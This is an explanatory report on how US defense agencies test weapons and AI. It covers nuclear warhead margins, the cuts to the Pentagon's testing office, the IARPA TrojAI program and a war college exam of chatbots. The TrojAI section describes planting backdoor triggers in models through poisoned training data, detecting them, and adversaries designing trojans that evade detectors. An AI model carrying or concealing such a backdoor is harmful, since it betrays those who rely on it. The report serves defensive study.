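Without explosive tests, the laboratories needed a way to express how confident they were in the warheads. Their method, the quantification of margins and uncertainties, starts from a point where the weapon would fail. For most modern warheads, one such point is the smallest primary explosion that can drive the second stage. The American Physical Society describes a drop below this minimum as the most likely way for a warhead's nuclear parts to degrade.

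The margin is the expected value minus the required value. Suppose, in arbitrary units, that the second stage requires 10, the laboratory expects the primary to deliver 16, and the uncertainty is 4. Then:

margin ÷ uncertainty = (16 − 10) ÷ 4 = 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5

A ratio above 1 means the margin is larger than the estimated uncertainty. The laboratory can improve a low ratio by changing the weapon or by learning more about it. Either raising the expected value to 18 or reducing the uncertainty to 3 would give a ratio of 2.

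Estimating the uncertainty is the difficult part. Both JASON (a group of scientists who advise the government) and a National Academies committee supported the general approach but criticized how the laboratories did it. They wanted clearer and more consistent definitions, and a better account of where the numbers depended on expert judgment.

These complaints matter because two laboratories could report the same ratio for risks that differ by a factor of 50. If the errors follow a bell curve and the uncertainty of 4 is one standard deviation, a ratio of 1.5 means that the primary has about a 7% chance of falling short. If 4 is two standard deviations, the chance is about 0.1%.

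They could also combine uncertainties differently. Suppose material properties contribute 3 and manufacturing contributes 1. Adding them gives 4. If the two uncertainties are independent, a statistician would usually take the square root of 3² + 1², which is about 3.2. The ratio then rises from 1.5 to 1.9, although nothing about the warhead has changed.

Neither calculation accounts for errors that nobody has thought of. Before the cold test of the W80, its designers had good reasons to expect a normal yield. If they had calculated a ratio, it would probably have looked fine. A rival laboratory with different models has some chance of noticing such an omission, but the aging problem shows that it may not.

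The method also needs a known failure threshold, which most AI tasks lack. Nobody knows what test score strike-planning software would need to help a headquarters rather than cause it to lose a battle, so there is no equivalent of the 10 to subtract. A score of 90% may be better than 85%, but both could be inadequate. Some narrow tasks do have a threshold. For example, a system that tracks incoming missiles has to produce an answer while there is still time to launch an interceptor.

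For other tasks, evaluators could look for a threshold by experiment, perhaps by inserting more and more errors into plans during an exercise until the staff's decisions got noticeably worse. But the result would probably vary with the scenario and the staff. The weapons laboratories had decades of explosive tests to help them find their thresholds.

### What a rival with full access is worth

The National Academies' 2015 study is the fullest outside assessment of the system. Its committee found that each laboratory took part in about 800 reviews a year, roughly half of them entirely internal. It called the review process "healthy and robust". But not all the committee's members were outsiders. A hearing record of the House Subcommittee on Strategic Forces lists one, Michael Anastasio, as director emeritus of both Los Alamos and Livermore.

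The committee looked for problems that review had missed and found no clear example. This is weaker evidence of effective review than it seems, because nobody detonates the warheads and a faulty one can sit unnoticed in storage.

Los Alamos and Livermore had modeled plutonium's behavior under pressure in fundamentally different ways. Comparing both approaches with the data resolved some long-standing disagreements and reduced the uncertainty in the laboratories' simulations. At Sandia, several in-house reviews missed a mathematical error in a safety signal. A reviewer from Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, who had never worked on weapons systems, found it, and the Air Force made changes. The National Academies also describe a nuclear fuel expert with no weapons experience who suggested a better way to study aging plutonium, which both design laboratories adopted.

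A rival isn't always the best reviewer, because people who have spent their careers designing warheads may share habits that outsiders don't have. But outsiders usually need someone to explain the problem first, and few could rebuild the whole analysis as a competing laboratory can.

The committee thought that few, if any, of the problems in its examples would have been found by explosive testing, whereas Miller and colleagues had found that tests uncovered most of the serious faults on their list. Both can be right, because an explosion shows whether the whole weapon works on that day, while a careful review is better for finding out why a material is slowly changing. It took an explosive test to reveal the W80's problem, and the loss of that kind of evidence is a weakness of the present system.

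Duplication is expensive, and the government has sometimes scaled it back. In 1996 and 1997, two independent teams examined the W76 submarine warhead's design, test history and inspection records. NNSA's laboratories later replaced this with smaller reviews that people found less cumbersome. But reviewers at Sandia saved more than $1 billion by finding a way to reuse parts of the B61 bomb. The committee judged that the benefits of keeping independent design teams probably exceeded the costs.

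It is also difficult to have rivals check each other's work without creating hostility between them. In the competition for the Reliable Replacement Warhead in the 2000s, each laboratory criticized the other's design at a large meeting with officials from NNSA and the Department of Defense. The criticism improved both designs. Livermore won, as Inside Defense reported, but Congress canceled the warhead before anyone had built a prototype. The National Academies found that the resentment and the distrust of NNSA persisted in 2015.

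The yearly reviews avoid this because no contract depends on them. Livermore's team reports privately to the Los Alamos director, which helps both sides speak frankly. But the director chooses which issues the team examines. A director who didn't want to hear about a problem could ask about something else, though the red team and the duty to report to Congress make this harder.

Rivalry does even less to counter an interest that both laboratories share. Each has a reason to reassure the government about its own warheads, and both have a reason to say that they need more research money. The directors' letters must state whether their scientific tools are adequate, so the people who would receive new equipment help decide whether the country needs it. They may be right, but a second laboratory that also wants more money is a poor check on the first one's budget.

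The two laboratories are also becoming more alike. Los Alamos National Laboratory says they increasingly share capabilities, and the National Academies reported concerns about shared computer codes and staff who move between them. Sharing saves money, but two laboratories running the same code could get the same wrong answer, as Newport's two depth instruments did.

In 2015 the committee also expected that within a decade or so, nobody at the design laboratories would have hands-on experience of designing and explosively testing a nuclear weapon. It recommended that the laboratories compete to design and build a prototype that would never enter the stockpile. Reviewers would then have to find out whether their own ideas worked, as far as non-nuclear tests could show.

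## The Pentagon's independent office for operational testing

For most weapons, the Army, Navy and Air Force test what they buy, and a small Pentagon office, DOT&E, checks the tests. The United States doesn't also pay for a rival laboratory. DOT&E's director answers to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress, so a program office can't choose its reviewer or threaten to hire another one. The secretary can still shrink the office, and did so in May 2025, though its legal duties stayed the same.

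### Why Congress wanted its own view

By the early 1980s, lawmakers believed that neither they nor the Pentagon's leaders knew how well the most expensive weapons worked, according to CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank*. In 1983 the Senate voted 91 to 5 for an independent test office. A letter from two members of Congress, published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), cites M16 rifle malfunctions in Vietnam and the Sergeant York's test failures as scandals behind the vote.

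The Sergeant York was an Army anti-aircraft gun, with two radar-directed cannons on a tank chassis, meant to protect tanks from helicopters and low-flying aircraft. The Army was still developing it in 1983, so only its early trials can have influenced the vote. It did poorly in operational tests in 1985 as well, and Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger canceled it that August. The tests led to the cancellation, but only after the Army had begun taking delivery of the guns.

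The dispute over the Bradley, an armored infantry carrier, was about what would happen when it was hit. James Burton, an Air Force colonel working in the Pentagon, wanted testers to fire real antitank weapons at Bradleys loaded with fuel and ammunition. He complained that the Army had filled the fuel tanks with water, so its tests couldn't show whether the vehicle would burn. According to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), Army officials allegedly misled lawmakers about the vehicle's performance. In 1986 Congress required live-fire testing, in which testers shoot at a system equipped for combat, and DOT&E now oversees it.

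### What the office can and can't do

DOT&E's first power is over test plans. By law, it must approve the plans for all operational testing of major defense acquisition programs, the Pentagon's term for its largest purchases. This is useful because a plan can settle the number of trials, the conditions and the definition of failure before anyone knows the results. TRW's engineers, by contrast, chose which signals to analyze after they had seen the flight.

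The office must also report on a major weapon before full-rate production. The factory builds a small batch, the service tests it, and the director reports on whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon works. The department can't proceed until the defense committees in Congress have received the report, but it can then buy the weapon even if the director found that it doesn't work. The legal requirement is therefore weaker than the "signoff" that CBS News says every weapon needs.

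The director must send Congress an annual report on the department's testing, with an unclassified version. The one for 2024 was 498 pages long.

The services' own test organizations run the tests, not DOT&E. DOT&E can't cancel a weapon or make a contractor fix one. Its influence comes from reporting its findings to the people who control the money, so it needs staff who understand the weapons well enough to argue with the service that wants them.

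### The order of May 2025

On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed the memo *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*. The memo cites an internal review that found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" in the office. Hegseth limited the office to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior executive, and put its existing senior executives on leave. He also ended all contractor support within seven days, though the office could ask for some of it back after 60 days.

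The complaint about redundancy has some basis, since the services already employ their own testers. But the services also want the weapons they test, and the two members of Congress write that the services have been reducing their own test capacity too.

The contractor support included the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), whose federally funded center supplied much of DOT&E's technical analysis. CBS News reported that IDA's president, retired general Norton Schwartz, told staff that the department was "terminating all IDA tasks" for the office and that IDA couldn't sustain its current workforce.

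Hegseth's memo put the savings at more than $300 million a year, from an office that cost about $377 million. Cutting roughly 100 civilian posts would have saved only about $25 million a year, even if each had cost $250,000. Most of the savings must have come from contracts and other programs, so a count of the office's own employees understates what it lost.

Sources count the office's staff differently. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) gives a combined total for civilian and military staff, while Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives GAO's count of civilian posts.

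| Source | Before | After | What the figures cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military Times | 94 | 46 | Civilians and military staff |
| CBS News | 118 | 30 | Civilian employees |
| Breaking Defense | 126 | 30 | Authorized civilian posts, of which 106 were filled before the cut |
| GAO's staffing table | 89 | 30 | Authorized civilian posts, unit by unit |

The sources agree on 30 civilian posts after the cut and differ mainly on how large the office was before it. Some count people and others count posts, including empty ones. GAO's table may add up to only 89 because it leaves out units the office later abolished, but that is a guess. The total after the cut could be 45 instead of 46, because the memo doesn't make clear whether the one senior executive is among the 30 civilians.

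By any of these counts, the office lost between half and about three-quarters of its staff. It later regained some, and by January 2026 it had 45 civilian posts.

### What GAO found a year later

GAO reported on the results in June 2026. DOT&E's action officers, who each follow particular weapons programs, told GAO that they now had more programs to cover, programs in fields they didn't know, or both. Military Times (2026) adds that the officers pointed to a lack of expertise in electronic warfare.

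The number of programs on the office's oversight list fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Some programs had finished testing, merged or ended, so not all of the drop was lost oversight. But the staff shrank proportionally more than the list. The office had about two programs for every authorized civilian post before the cut and nearly four in January 2026, even after recovering some posts.

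The losses were very uneven. In GAO's table, the land warfare group shrank from 19 posts to five, while the cyber group went from ten to nine. The reorganization also abolished two directorates. One covered space and missile defense, and a new space unit has taken over some of its work. The other handled strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, and work on AI would have fit there, judging by its name.

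The office also lost rank. Its senior deputies had roughly the standing of a two-star general when they dealt with the services, but their replacements were more junior civil servants who also kept their old jobs. The director told GAO he was trying to upgrade these posts. In a department organized by rank, a service can more easily ignore bad news from a junior official.

Two other problems concerned access. IDA managed the central store of the department's raw test data, so when its contract stopped, the action officers lost access to the data for about two months. An outside body that sells no weapons is a reasonable keeper for such data, but the government had no other way to get it. GAO asked Congress to consider whether the department needs a repository of its own. The reorganization also reduced the office's secure workspace, where staff can read classified material. This is especially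 awkward for single-customer systems, because even cleared experts need a secure room to examine those that are secret.

The largest gap was in rapid development. A route called the middle tier of acquisition lets a service skip many of the usual steps and build a prototype or field a weapon within about five years. Congress gave DOT&E $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to watch more of these programs, but as of February 2026, only 15 of roughly 110 were on its list. Action officers worried that the services could use this route to avoid tests that the law would otherwise require. They had no proof that any service had done so, but use of the route is growing, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026).

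Some of this evidence is the opinion of staff who probably want more colleagues, but the figures on posts, programs and lost data don't depend on anyone's opinion. GAO didn't identify any weapon that had reached troops with an undetected fault, though a year is too short to expect one, and an overworked office is less likely to notice a fault.

### The reports come off the website

On July 30, 2026, DOT&E removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website, according to the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO, 2026). Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*, citing Bloomberg, attributes the order to Amy Henninger, the office's director. According to Defense News, a defense official said that foreign adversaries could use AI to assemble detailed profiles of American weaknesses from the reports.

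The worry has some basis, because a language model can search thousands of pages for a pattern much faster than an analyst can. But the old reports had been public for years, and POGO has republished them, so hiding them now protects very little. The argument is stronger for future reports, but the law requires the office to give Congress an unclassified version, and POGO points to a second statute that requires the department to post such reports on a public website.

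Congress can still read the reports, but journalists, academics and other outsiders lose information, and they already see very little of a system with one customer.

### A board that can waive tests

In January 2026 the department issued an AI strategy under its newer name, the Department of War (2026). The strategy lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" the department must eliminate. It creates a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and may waive any requirement not set by statute. Hegseth said in a speech that the department now treats such barriers as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences" (quoted in Lopez, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*).

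The board can't waive DOT&E's approval of test plans for major programs, its report before full-rate production, or the live-fire law. But these protections mostly cover large weapons, and the military buys much of its AI in small purchases. Smack Technologies' agreement to prototype Omega, for example, is far too small to make Omega a major program. DOT&E can add smaller programs to its list, but it has too few staff to monitor them. Most test rules for a system like Omega are therefore likely to come from department policy, which the board can waive.

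The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering set up the board. The same official writes the department's policy on developmental testing, according to GAO, and is its chief technology officer, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*. The person in charge of getting AI to the troops quickly can thus waive the rules for testing it. One advantage is that a single official can weigh the value of a test against the delay it would cause. But the strategy doesn't give DOT&E a vote on the board or require the board to publish its reasons.

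There appears to be no public record of the board waiving anything, so outsiders can't tell whether it has done nothing, removed only rules that deserved to go, or waived rules recklessly. The strategy also calls for one part of the department to quickly accept another's security approval of the same software, which could save a lot of repeated work without reducing safety.

The strategy also calls for the department to have the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release. Running the 59 failure-free trials that support a claim of 95% reliability in that time would mean about two realistic trials a day. Evaluators could do this for a narrow task that a computer can score, but they could hardly do it for one that needs a headquarters staff and an exercise.

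*Governance as a "Blocker"*, a 2026 law article, argues that the strategy turns oversight into an exception to be negotiated. Its better point is that officials need experience to know which rules they can safely waive, and the department has been losing experienced buyers to retirements, buyouts and layoffs.

### Is slow testing a danger too?

The department argues that soldiers also die because they lack equipment that is still being tested. It wrote in its strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Military Times reports that Hegseth said in November 2025, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". In other words, he would accept more faulty purchases so that troops don't fight with outdated equipment.

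He has good reason to complain. In 2025 GAO found that 79 major programs expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver their first usable capability, up from ten years in 2019. The argument is even stronger for AI, because a careful evaluation of a model nobody uses any longer has little value.

GAO's December 2025 report supports part of this, finding that military testing is mostly reactive. Testers often arrive after the main decisions, when the faults they find are expensive to fix. GAO made 13 recommendations to bring military testing closer to the practices of leading companies, for example by involving testers when the department first plans a purchase. The department agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

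GAO called testing "the canary in the coal mine" because tests expose plans that were unrealistic from the start. It did not conclude that testing makes weapons late. If GAO is right, removing the tests would leave the department with the same bad plans and less warning about them. GAO's remedy would also take more of the testers' time, since they would join at the planning stage and follow the program for years. By August 2026 the department had not acted on any of the 13 recommendations, according to the letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office.

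DOT&E itself has joined the push for speed. Its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) proposes to break down the divisions between contractor, developmental and operational testing, and to use data from all three. This makes sense when trials are scarce, because testers can avoid firing a second missile if one shot provides the data that both engineers and soldiers need.

It also makes DOT&E more dependent on evidence from people with a stake in the result. The five scientists who reviewed TRW's warhead software were competent, but they started from data that the contractors had selected. To avoid the same problem, the office needs enough staff to obtain raw data and understand how the contractor produced it. Testers who help shape a design may also become attached to it. The annual report states that DOT&E has kept its objectivity and independence. That may be true, but the statement is weak evidence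 because an office that had lost them would probably make the same claim.

Speed and testing conflict less than both sides sometimes suggest, because an evaluator can be useful without delaying a weapon. Captains went on firing the Mark 14 torpedo once they knew how much to correct its depth setting. The action officers warned GAO about weapons arriving with "undocumented" shortfalls. A department in a hurry could field an imperfect AI system early and tell its users exactly where it fails, provided someone has had time to identify those failures.

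### A legal duty without the staff to carry it out

Robert Behler, who ran DOT&E during the first Trump administration, said that 30 people couldn't do everything the law requires of the office, and he singled out the annual report as an enormous job. The office did publish one in March 2026, which counts against the strongest version of his warning, but a report can come out on time even if the work behind it is much less thorough.

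Objections came from both parties. Roger Wicker, the Republican who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, said the cuts would amount to "a reversal of congressional policy". In the defense act for fiscal 2026, Congress then required the secretary to request enough money for the director to carry out the office's duties, including money for contracts with federally funded centers. It also gave the office 60 days after the enactment of a spending law to report on how the reorganization had affected testing. As of May 2026 the office hadn't delivered that report.

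A legal requirement for "enough" staff is weak protection when the secretary who made the cuts also prepares the budget request. In the 1990s, the Air Force similarly left the Aerospace Corporation's role in place but paid for less of its work. The law on nuclear warheads protects the laboratory directors' letters from editing, but those directors also have large laboratories to draw on. DOT&E can still report directly to Congress, but it has far fewer people to find out what it should report.

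GAO made no formal recommendations in June 2026, but it put several questions to Congress, including whether the law should explicitly require DOT&E to oversee rapid and classified programs, and whether the director has enough authority over the number and rank of the office's staff. The first change would do more for military AI, much of which is small, classified or developed quickly. But Congress would have to make both changes together, because adding the roughly 95 rapid programs that DOT&E doesn't cover would bring its oversight list back to about 268, close to its size when the office had 126 civilian posts.

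## Public tests built for problems only the government has

An agency short of qualified evaluators can try to recruit outsiders, who can't see a secret system but can work on an unclassified problem that resembles the secret one. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, did this on a large scale with TrojAI, a program on how to detect AI models that someone has secretly sabotaged.

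A trojan, or backdoor, is hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The page for IARPA's *TrojAI* gives the example of a model that tells soldiers from civilians by their clothing but has learned to treat anyone with a military patch as a civilian. An ordinary accuracy test wouldn't reveal the sabotage, because the model behaves normally when there is no patch.

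IARPA announced the program in 2019, when research on trojans was at an early stage. The program's managers, testers and researchers describe its history and results in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026).

### How IARPA made the problem public

IARPA wanted to help an agency that has to decide whether to trust a supplier's finished model without seeing how the supplier trained it. IARPA could describe that situation without revealing secrets, and the test team built its examples from harmless material. In the early rounds, the models classified street signs pasted onto city scenes. To plant a trojan, the team added mislabeled pictures of signs with a trigger, such as a red polygon, to a model's training data.

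For each round, the team trained a large collection of models, altered about half of them, and usually divided the collection into three sets. It published the training set with the answers so that anyone could develop a detector. It kept the test and holdout sets to itself. Data withheld from developers in this way are called held-back test data.

Researchers packaged their detectors as software and sent them to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. NIST ran the software on its own machines, which were cut off from the internet, and posted the scores on a public leaderboard. If NIST had sent out the test models instead, people could have studied them by hand, and the scores would have measured their skill as well as the software's performance.

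Teams could resubmit roughly every 12 hours, so they could also cheat, even unintentionally, by keeping each small change that raised their score and slowly fitting their detector to the hidden test set. The holdout set was meant to catch this. After the first round in 2020, several teams also met the target on the holdout set, according to NIST's *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020). NIST then released both hidden sets and built new ones for the next round.

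The testers were separate from the researchers they judged. NIST shared the testing with the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory and two FFRDCs, the Software Engineering Institute and Sandia. The chip designer Arm, the International Computer Science Institute, Peraton and SRI International led the funded research teams. So, unlike TRW with its warhead software, no research team chose the data used to judge its own detector. IARPA paid both groups, and its claims that the program succeeded come from participants, but their report includes many unflattering results.

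Reese and colleagues list 27 datasets containing 19,264 models, and elsewhere count 26 rounds, 24 of them on detection. The team trained at least another 28,235 models that it didn't use because they were surplus or not accurate enough. It also made the researchers' job more realistic over time by publishing fewer examples. The first round came with 1,000 training models, but some later ones had only two, one clean and one altered.

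### A scoring rule that teams learned to play

At first the leaderboard scored detectors by cross-entropy, which is −ln(*p*) for each model, where *p* is the probability the detector gave to the correct answer. Lower scores are better. A detector that always answers "50%" scores 0.693, and the target in the early rounds was about half that, 0.345.

Suppose a detector is right about nine models out of ten. If it reports 90% confidence every time, its average is:

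(9 × 0.105 + 2.303) ÷ 10 = 0.325

That passes. If the detector reports 99.9% confidence every time, its one mistake gets a penalty of 6.9 and its average penalty is 0.69, about the same as always answering "50%". Teams therefore spent a lot of time adjusting the confidence their detectors reported, which improved scores without finding any more trojans.

The testers eventually switched to AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen altered model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

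### What the detectors achieved

Researchers settled on two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the numbers that make up a model. It is fast but works less well on large models. Trigger inversion searches for a small change to the input that reliably makes the model misbehave. It takes much more computing but was arguably more successful. The table gives its best reported scores in some of the rounds.

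| Task of the models, and round | Models in the hidden test set | Best AUC for trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying images, June 2020 | 100 | 0.91 |
| Classifying images, February 2021 | 288 | 0.93 |
| Judging the sentiment of text, March 2021 | 504 | 0.95 |
| Finding objects in images, August 2022 | 144 | 0.96 |
| Classifying images, September 2022 | 216 | 0.86 |
| Playing a simple game, July 2023 | 238 | 1.00 |
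| Spotting hackers' command traffic, February 2024 | 48 | 0.71 |
| Generating language, April 2024 | 12 | 1.00 |

These scores are impressive for a field that barely existed in 2019, but they come from the best team in each round. In February 2021, another team using trigger inversion scored only 0.61.

The perfect score on language models is weaker evidence than it looks, because the hidden set had only 12 models and the testers had made the trojans too obvious. One trigger was the phrase "mercury laboratory thermometer", and the altered model tended to complete the phrase when given its first word. The testers used subtler methods afterward. The largest models in the program had nine billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial models, and Reese and colleagues call the security of today's largest models an unsolved problem.

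Removing a trojan proved harder than finding one. A repair's score was the proportional drop in the trigger's success rate multiplied by the fraction of the model's general ability that survived. For a clean model, the testers set the first factor to 1. In one snapshot of the leaderboard for language models, the best repair scored 0.52, and triggers still worked 66% of the time on average. The published averages imply that nine of the 21 models were clean, so a program that did nothing would have scored about 0.43. Repairs to image classifiers worked much better, with one method scoring at least 0.94.

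Clean models also caused false alarms. A model that has only seen cows on grass may learn to rely on the grass, and an attacker could exploit that accidental weakness much like a planted one. These false alarms complicated scoring, but discovering them was useful for anyone who has to decide whether a model is safe.

### Did a research community form?

Kristopher Reese, the IARPA program's manager, said in an interview for SIGNAL Media's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves 'Massive Scientific Impact'* that the program had produced more than 150 publications. He also said that Britain's Alan Turing Institute, which wasn't part of the program, had used the program's data to develop defenses. But most of the publications came from teams that IARPA was paying, and according to the final report, the organizers had hoped for more outside participation.

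Others have run contests on the same problem. Mazeika et al. (2023) describe one with separate tracks for detecting trojans and for designing trojans that are hard to detect. The results of the Anti-BAD Challenge (2026), a contest in removing backdoors, came out in February. The winner averaged 91% on a score that combines usefulness with backdoor removal, but its lowest score on any of the six tasks was 76%.

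TrojAI was probably an easier case than most military problems. Companies also download models from strangers, so a researcher who learns to detect trojans has skills that civilian employers want. Few academics would build a career on judging plans for air strikes. Paying researchers can partly make up for this, but they may lose interest when the contracts end.

### An oral exam for chatbots

More recent tests mostly start from commercial models and ask whether they are any good at military work. The US Army War College, which educates senior officers, gave four of them its oral comprehensive examination in early 2026 and called the project MilBench. Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton (2026) report the results in *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?*

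Three faculty panels questioned ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.2 aloud. They drew two or three opening questions from the official list of 12 and then improvised, as they do with students. The models had no course materials. Examiners graded how well each model integrated course concepts, thought strategically and communicated.

No examiner failed any of the models, although students need at least a B in all three categories and ChatGPT received at least one B-minus in one of them. Claude averaged 3.98 on the college's 4.33-point scale, and the other three models averaged between 3.28 and 3.38. Boyce and colleagues found Claude's lead statistically significant, and it held across all three panels. But their calculation probably overstates the certainty, because the 57 category grades it uses came from only eight examiners, who gave several grades to the same performance.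 The examiners were volunteers and knew they were grading AI.

The follow-up questions revealed faults that a multiple-choice test would have missed. ChatGPT described an outdated Pentagon process as current and invented a reference to the college's curriculum. Gemini's answers got worse as the exam went on. The college has published its protocol, so other military schools can repeat the exam with their own faculty and newer models.

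The meaning of a pass is less clear. A human officer who takes the exam also has a career in which other people have watched them make decisions. A model has no such record, and it may have read far more strategy than any student without being able to use it. Boyce and colleagues claim only that the models showed strategic knowledge at the level the exam measures. They also cite war games in which commercial models failed at abductive reasoning, or working out the best explanation from incomplete evidence. If both findings are right, an agency that relied on the exam alone would have overestimated the models.

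### Plans for permanent tests

NIST used hidden data again in its AI Technology Evaluation, launched in July 2026. Developers can volunteer their models for testing on data they have never seen, and NIST (2026) says they will learn how their models compare with others on the same data. The page for NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* lists the first tasks, which involve analyzing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety. None is specifically military, but the arrangement would suit military data too. Its main weakness is that a company expecting a bad result can choose not to take part.

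In March 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, asked companies for a system that would test each new AI model against mission-specific benchmarks when it is released. According to Michael Peck in Military Times, the system would compare people working alone, AI working alone, and the two together. It would also simulate failing networks and attacks by an enemy's AI, and it must not favor any vendor.

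The comparison with people working alone is the best part of the request. A model can write excellent plans and still make a headquarters worse, for example if officers spend longer checking its work than they would have spent planning. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, calls such comparisons uplift studies and wants the military to run them routinely. CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation* reports that studies of benchmarks for language models grew from 54 in 2022 to 8,208 in 2025, and that only about 2% concerned defense. Most of those covered cyberattacks and biosecurity. The count comes from a simple search of public papers, so it omits any secret benchmarks, and CSIS is proposing to organize the missing benchmarks itself. Still, the gap is so large that a better search probably wouldn't close it.

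The Pentagon has relied on the company Scale AI to help develop its tests since 2024. A memo published by the Federation of American Scientists, *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, recommends that the government lead this work instead, keep a central collection of benchmarks, and test products before awarding a contract. Testing before the award is a good idea because the program office has a stake in the product once it has chosen it. But the proposed budget increase of $10 million looks small, since evaluating one advanced model can cost millions, according to the memo.

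### Does a good public score predict success on the secret task?

All these projects assume that a system that does well on the public problem will also do well on the secret one. TrojAI offers some evidence on this, because its testers ran detectors on models they weren't designed for.

The precautions against tuning to the hidden test seem to have worked, at least in the February 2021 round. The testers found that detectors submitted to that round often did better on the published training models than on the hidden ones, but not noticeably better on the test set than on the holdout set.

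The holdout set came from the same production line as the test set, so it could show whether a team had memorized the test, but not whether the team's detector would work on models that someone else had built differently. To find that out, the testers ran detectors from each of three image classification rounds on the other rounds' models. One team's detectors did well in their own round and poorly in the rounds before and after it. Another team's submissions gradually got better at handling all three, which is encouraging, but these rounds were much more alike than a public dataset and a classified one are likely to be.

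Detectors had mixed results on weaker triggers. Four detectors had perfect scores on the 12 language models, whose triggers worked more than 95% of the time. When the testers tried them on models with less reliable triggers, the worst scored about the same as guessing. In a similar experiment from an earlier round on question answering, however, the typical detector's AUC fell by less than 0.05. The testers could not have predicted from the original scores which set of detectors would still work on weaker triggers.

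The share of a detector's alarms that are correct also depends on how many models are altered. Suppose a detector catches 90% of altered models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. In a test where half the models are altered, nine out of ten alarms are correct. If only one model in 1,000 is altered in practice, fewer than one alarm in 100 is correct. An agency might still find the detector useful for choosing which models to inspect more closely, but not for rejecting suppliers.

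Finally, an enemy can use the public leaderboard, datasets and papers to learn which kinds of trojan the detectors find, then plant a different kind. The contest that Mazeika et al. describe tried to reproduce this by using the winning hard-to-detect trojan in its final round. That is better than a fixed test, but contestants with a deadline are a poor substitute for an intelligence service with years to prepare. Despite this risk, openness is probably worthwhile while defenders still know little, because an enemy can also do its own research in private.

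### Measuring the gap with a sealed second test

An agency can measure the gap by freezing the software that did best in public, having cleared testers run it on classified data inside a secure facility, and subtracting the secret score from the public one. The developers never see the data and receive only a score, or perhaps nothing. The National Security Agency already has a secret benchmark and could use the same procedure to compare its results with public scores.

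Suppose a system gets 90% of 400 public cases right and 75% of 100 secret ones. The gap is 15 percentage points, and the uncertainty at 95% confidence is:

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 400 + 0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.09

So the true gap is probably between 6 and 24 points. With only 20 secret cases, the margin of error would be about plus or minus 19 points, and the agency couldn't rule out that there was no gap.

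The agency should test several systems, including some that did badly in public. If every system scores about 15 points lower than it did in public, the public contest still identifies the best system, and the agency can adjust the scores. If the ranking changes, the contest has been rewarding the wrong thing and needs redesigning. The agency could tell researchers whether the ranking changed without revealing any secret examples.

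Even the secret test for trojans would have to rely partly on imitations, since an agency is unlikely to have hundreds of models that a foreign service has sabotaged. Cleared experts could build these imitations from what they know of that service's methods. The agency could much more easily supply real classified images to test a tool that finds vehicles in satellite pictures.

Each score an agency reports back to developers also gives them a little information about the hidden data, so the agency should allow few attempts and replace the test cases from time to time. NIST could publish its old test sets and let outsiders look for mistakes in them. An agency can't do that with classified data, so it would need a second cleared team to check the answers.

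A company may object too, because handing over a model exposes the company's trade secrets. In August 2026, Google DeepMind's *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) described a trial of evaluations in cryptographically secure environments. In principle, such a system could let a company and an agency run a test together without either seeing the other's secrets. It would be most useful for a model that the company hosts itself, since an agency that already runs the model on its own classified computers has less need of it.

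## Project Maven's target-finding software

Project Maven is the Pentagon's best-known AI program. Its models find objects such as people and vehicles in drone and satellite images, and soldiers use the results to choose targets. Maven's testers could try AI models on real military video, which public contests lack. The program once caught a supplier's mistake before it reached the troops, and most of the earlier cases have no comparable success. But its most recent public accuracy figures date from 2024, two years before the United States used the system in a war with Iran.

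### From drone video to targets

In 2017 the U.S. military was recording far more video than its analysts could watch. Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel, proposed using AI to review some of the footage. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson's book on Maven, describes the first demonstration, in which a model put a white dot on the screen whenever a certain object appeared. A startup had trained the model for $120,000. Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, approved the project in April 2017.

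By the end of the year Maven had models running in Somalia, where special operations troops found them useless and disconnected them. Manson says in Texas Public Radio's *The secret campaign within the Pentagon to bring AI into combat* (2026) that early models mistook trees for people, rocks for buildings and a cloud for a school bus. The troops later found some use for the software, though more than half of its detections were still wrong. During one raid it detected a person hiding in the bushes whom the human screeners had all missed.

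At first, the detections appeared in each unit's existing video software. Cukor wanted a single digital map on which an officer could click a dot to target it. Palantir, a data-analysis company, built the version that prevailed, the Maven Smart System. Manson says in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) that the system takes in about 179 data feeds, including intercepted signals.

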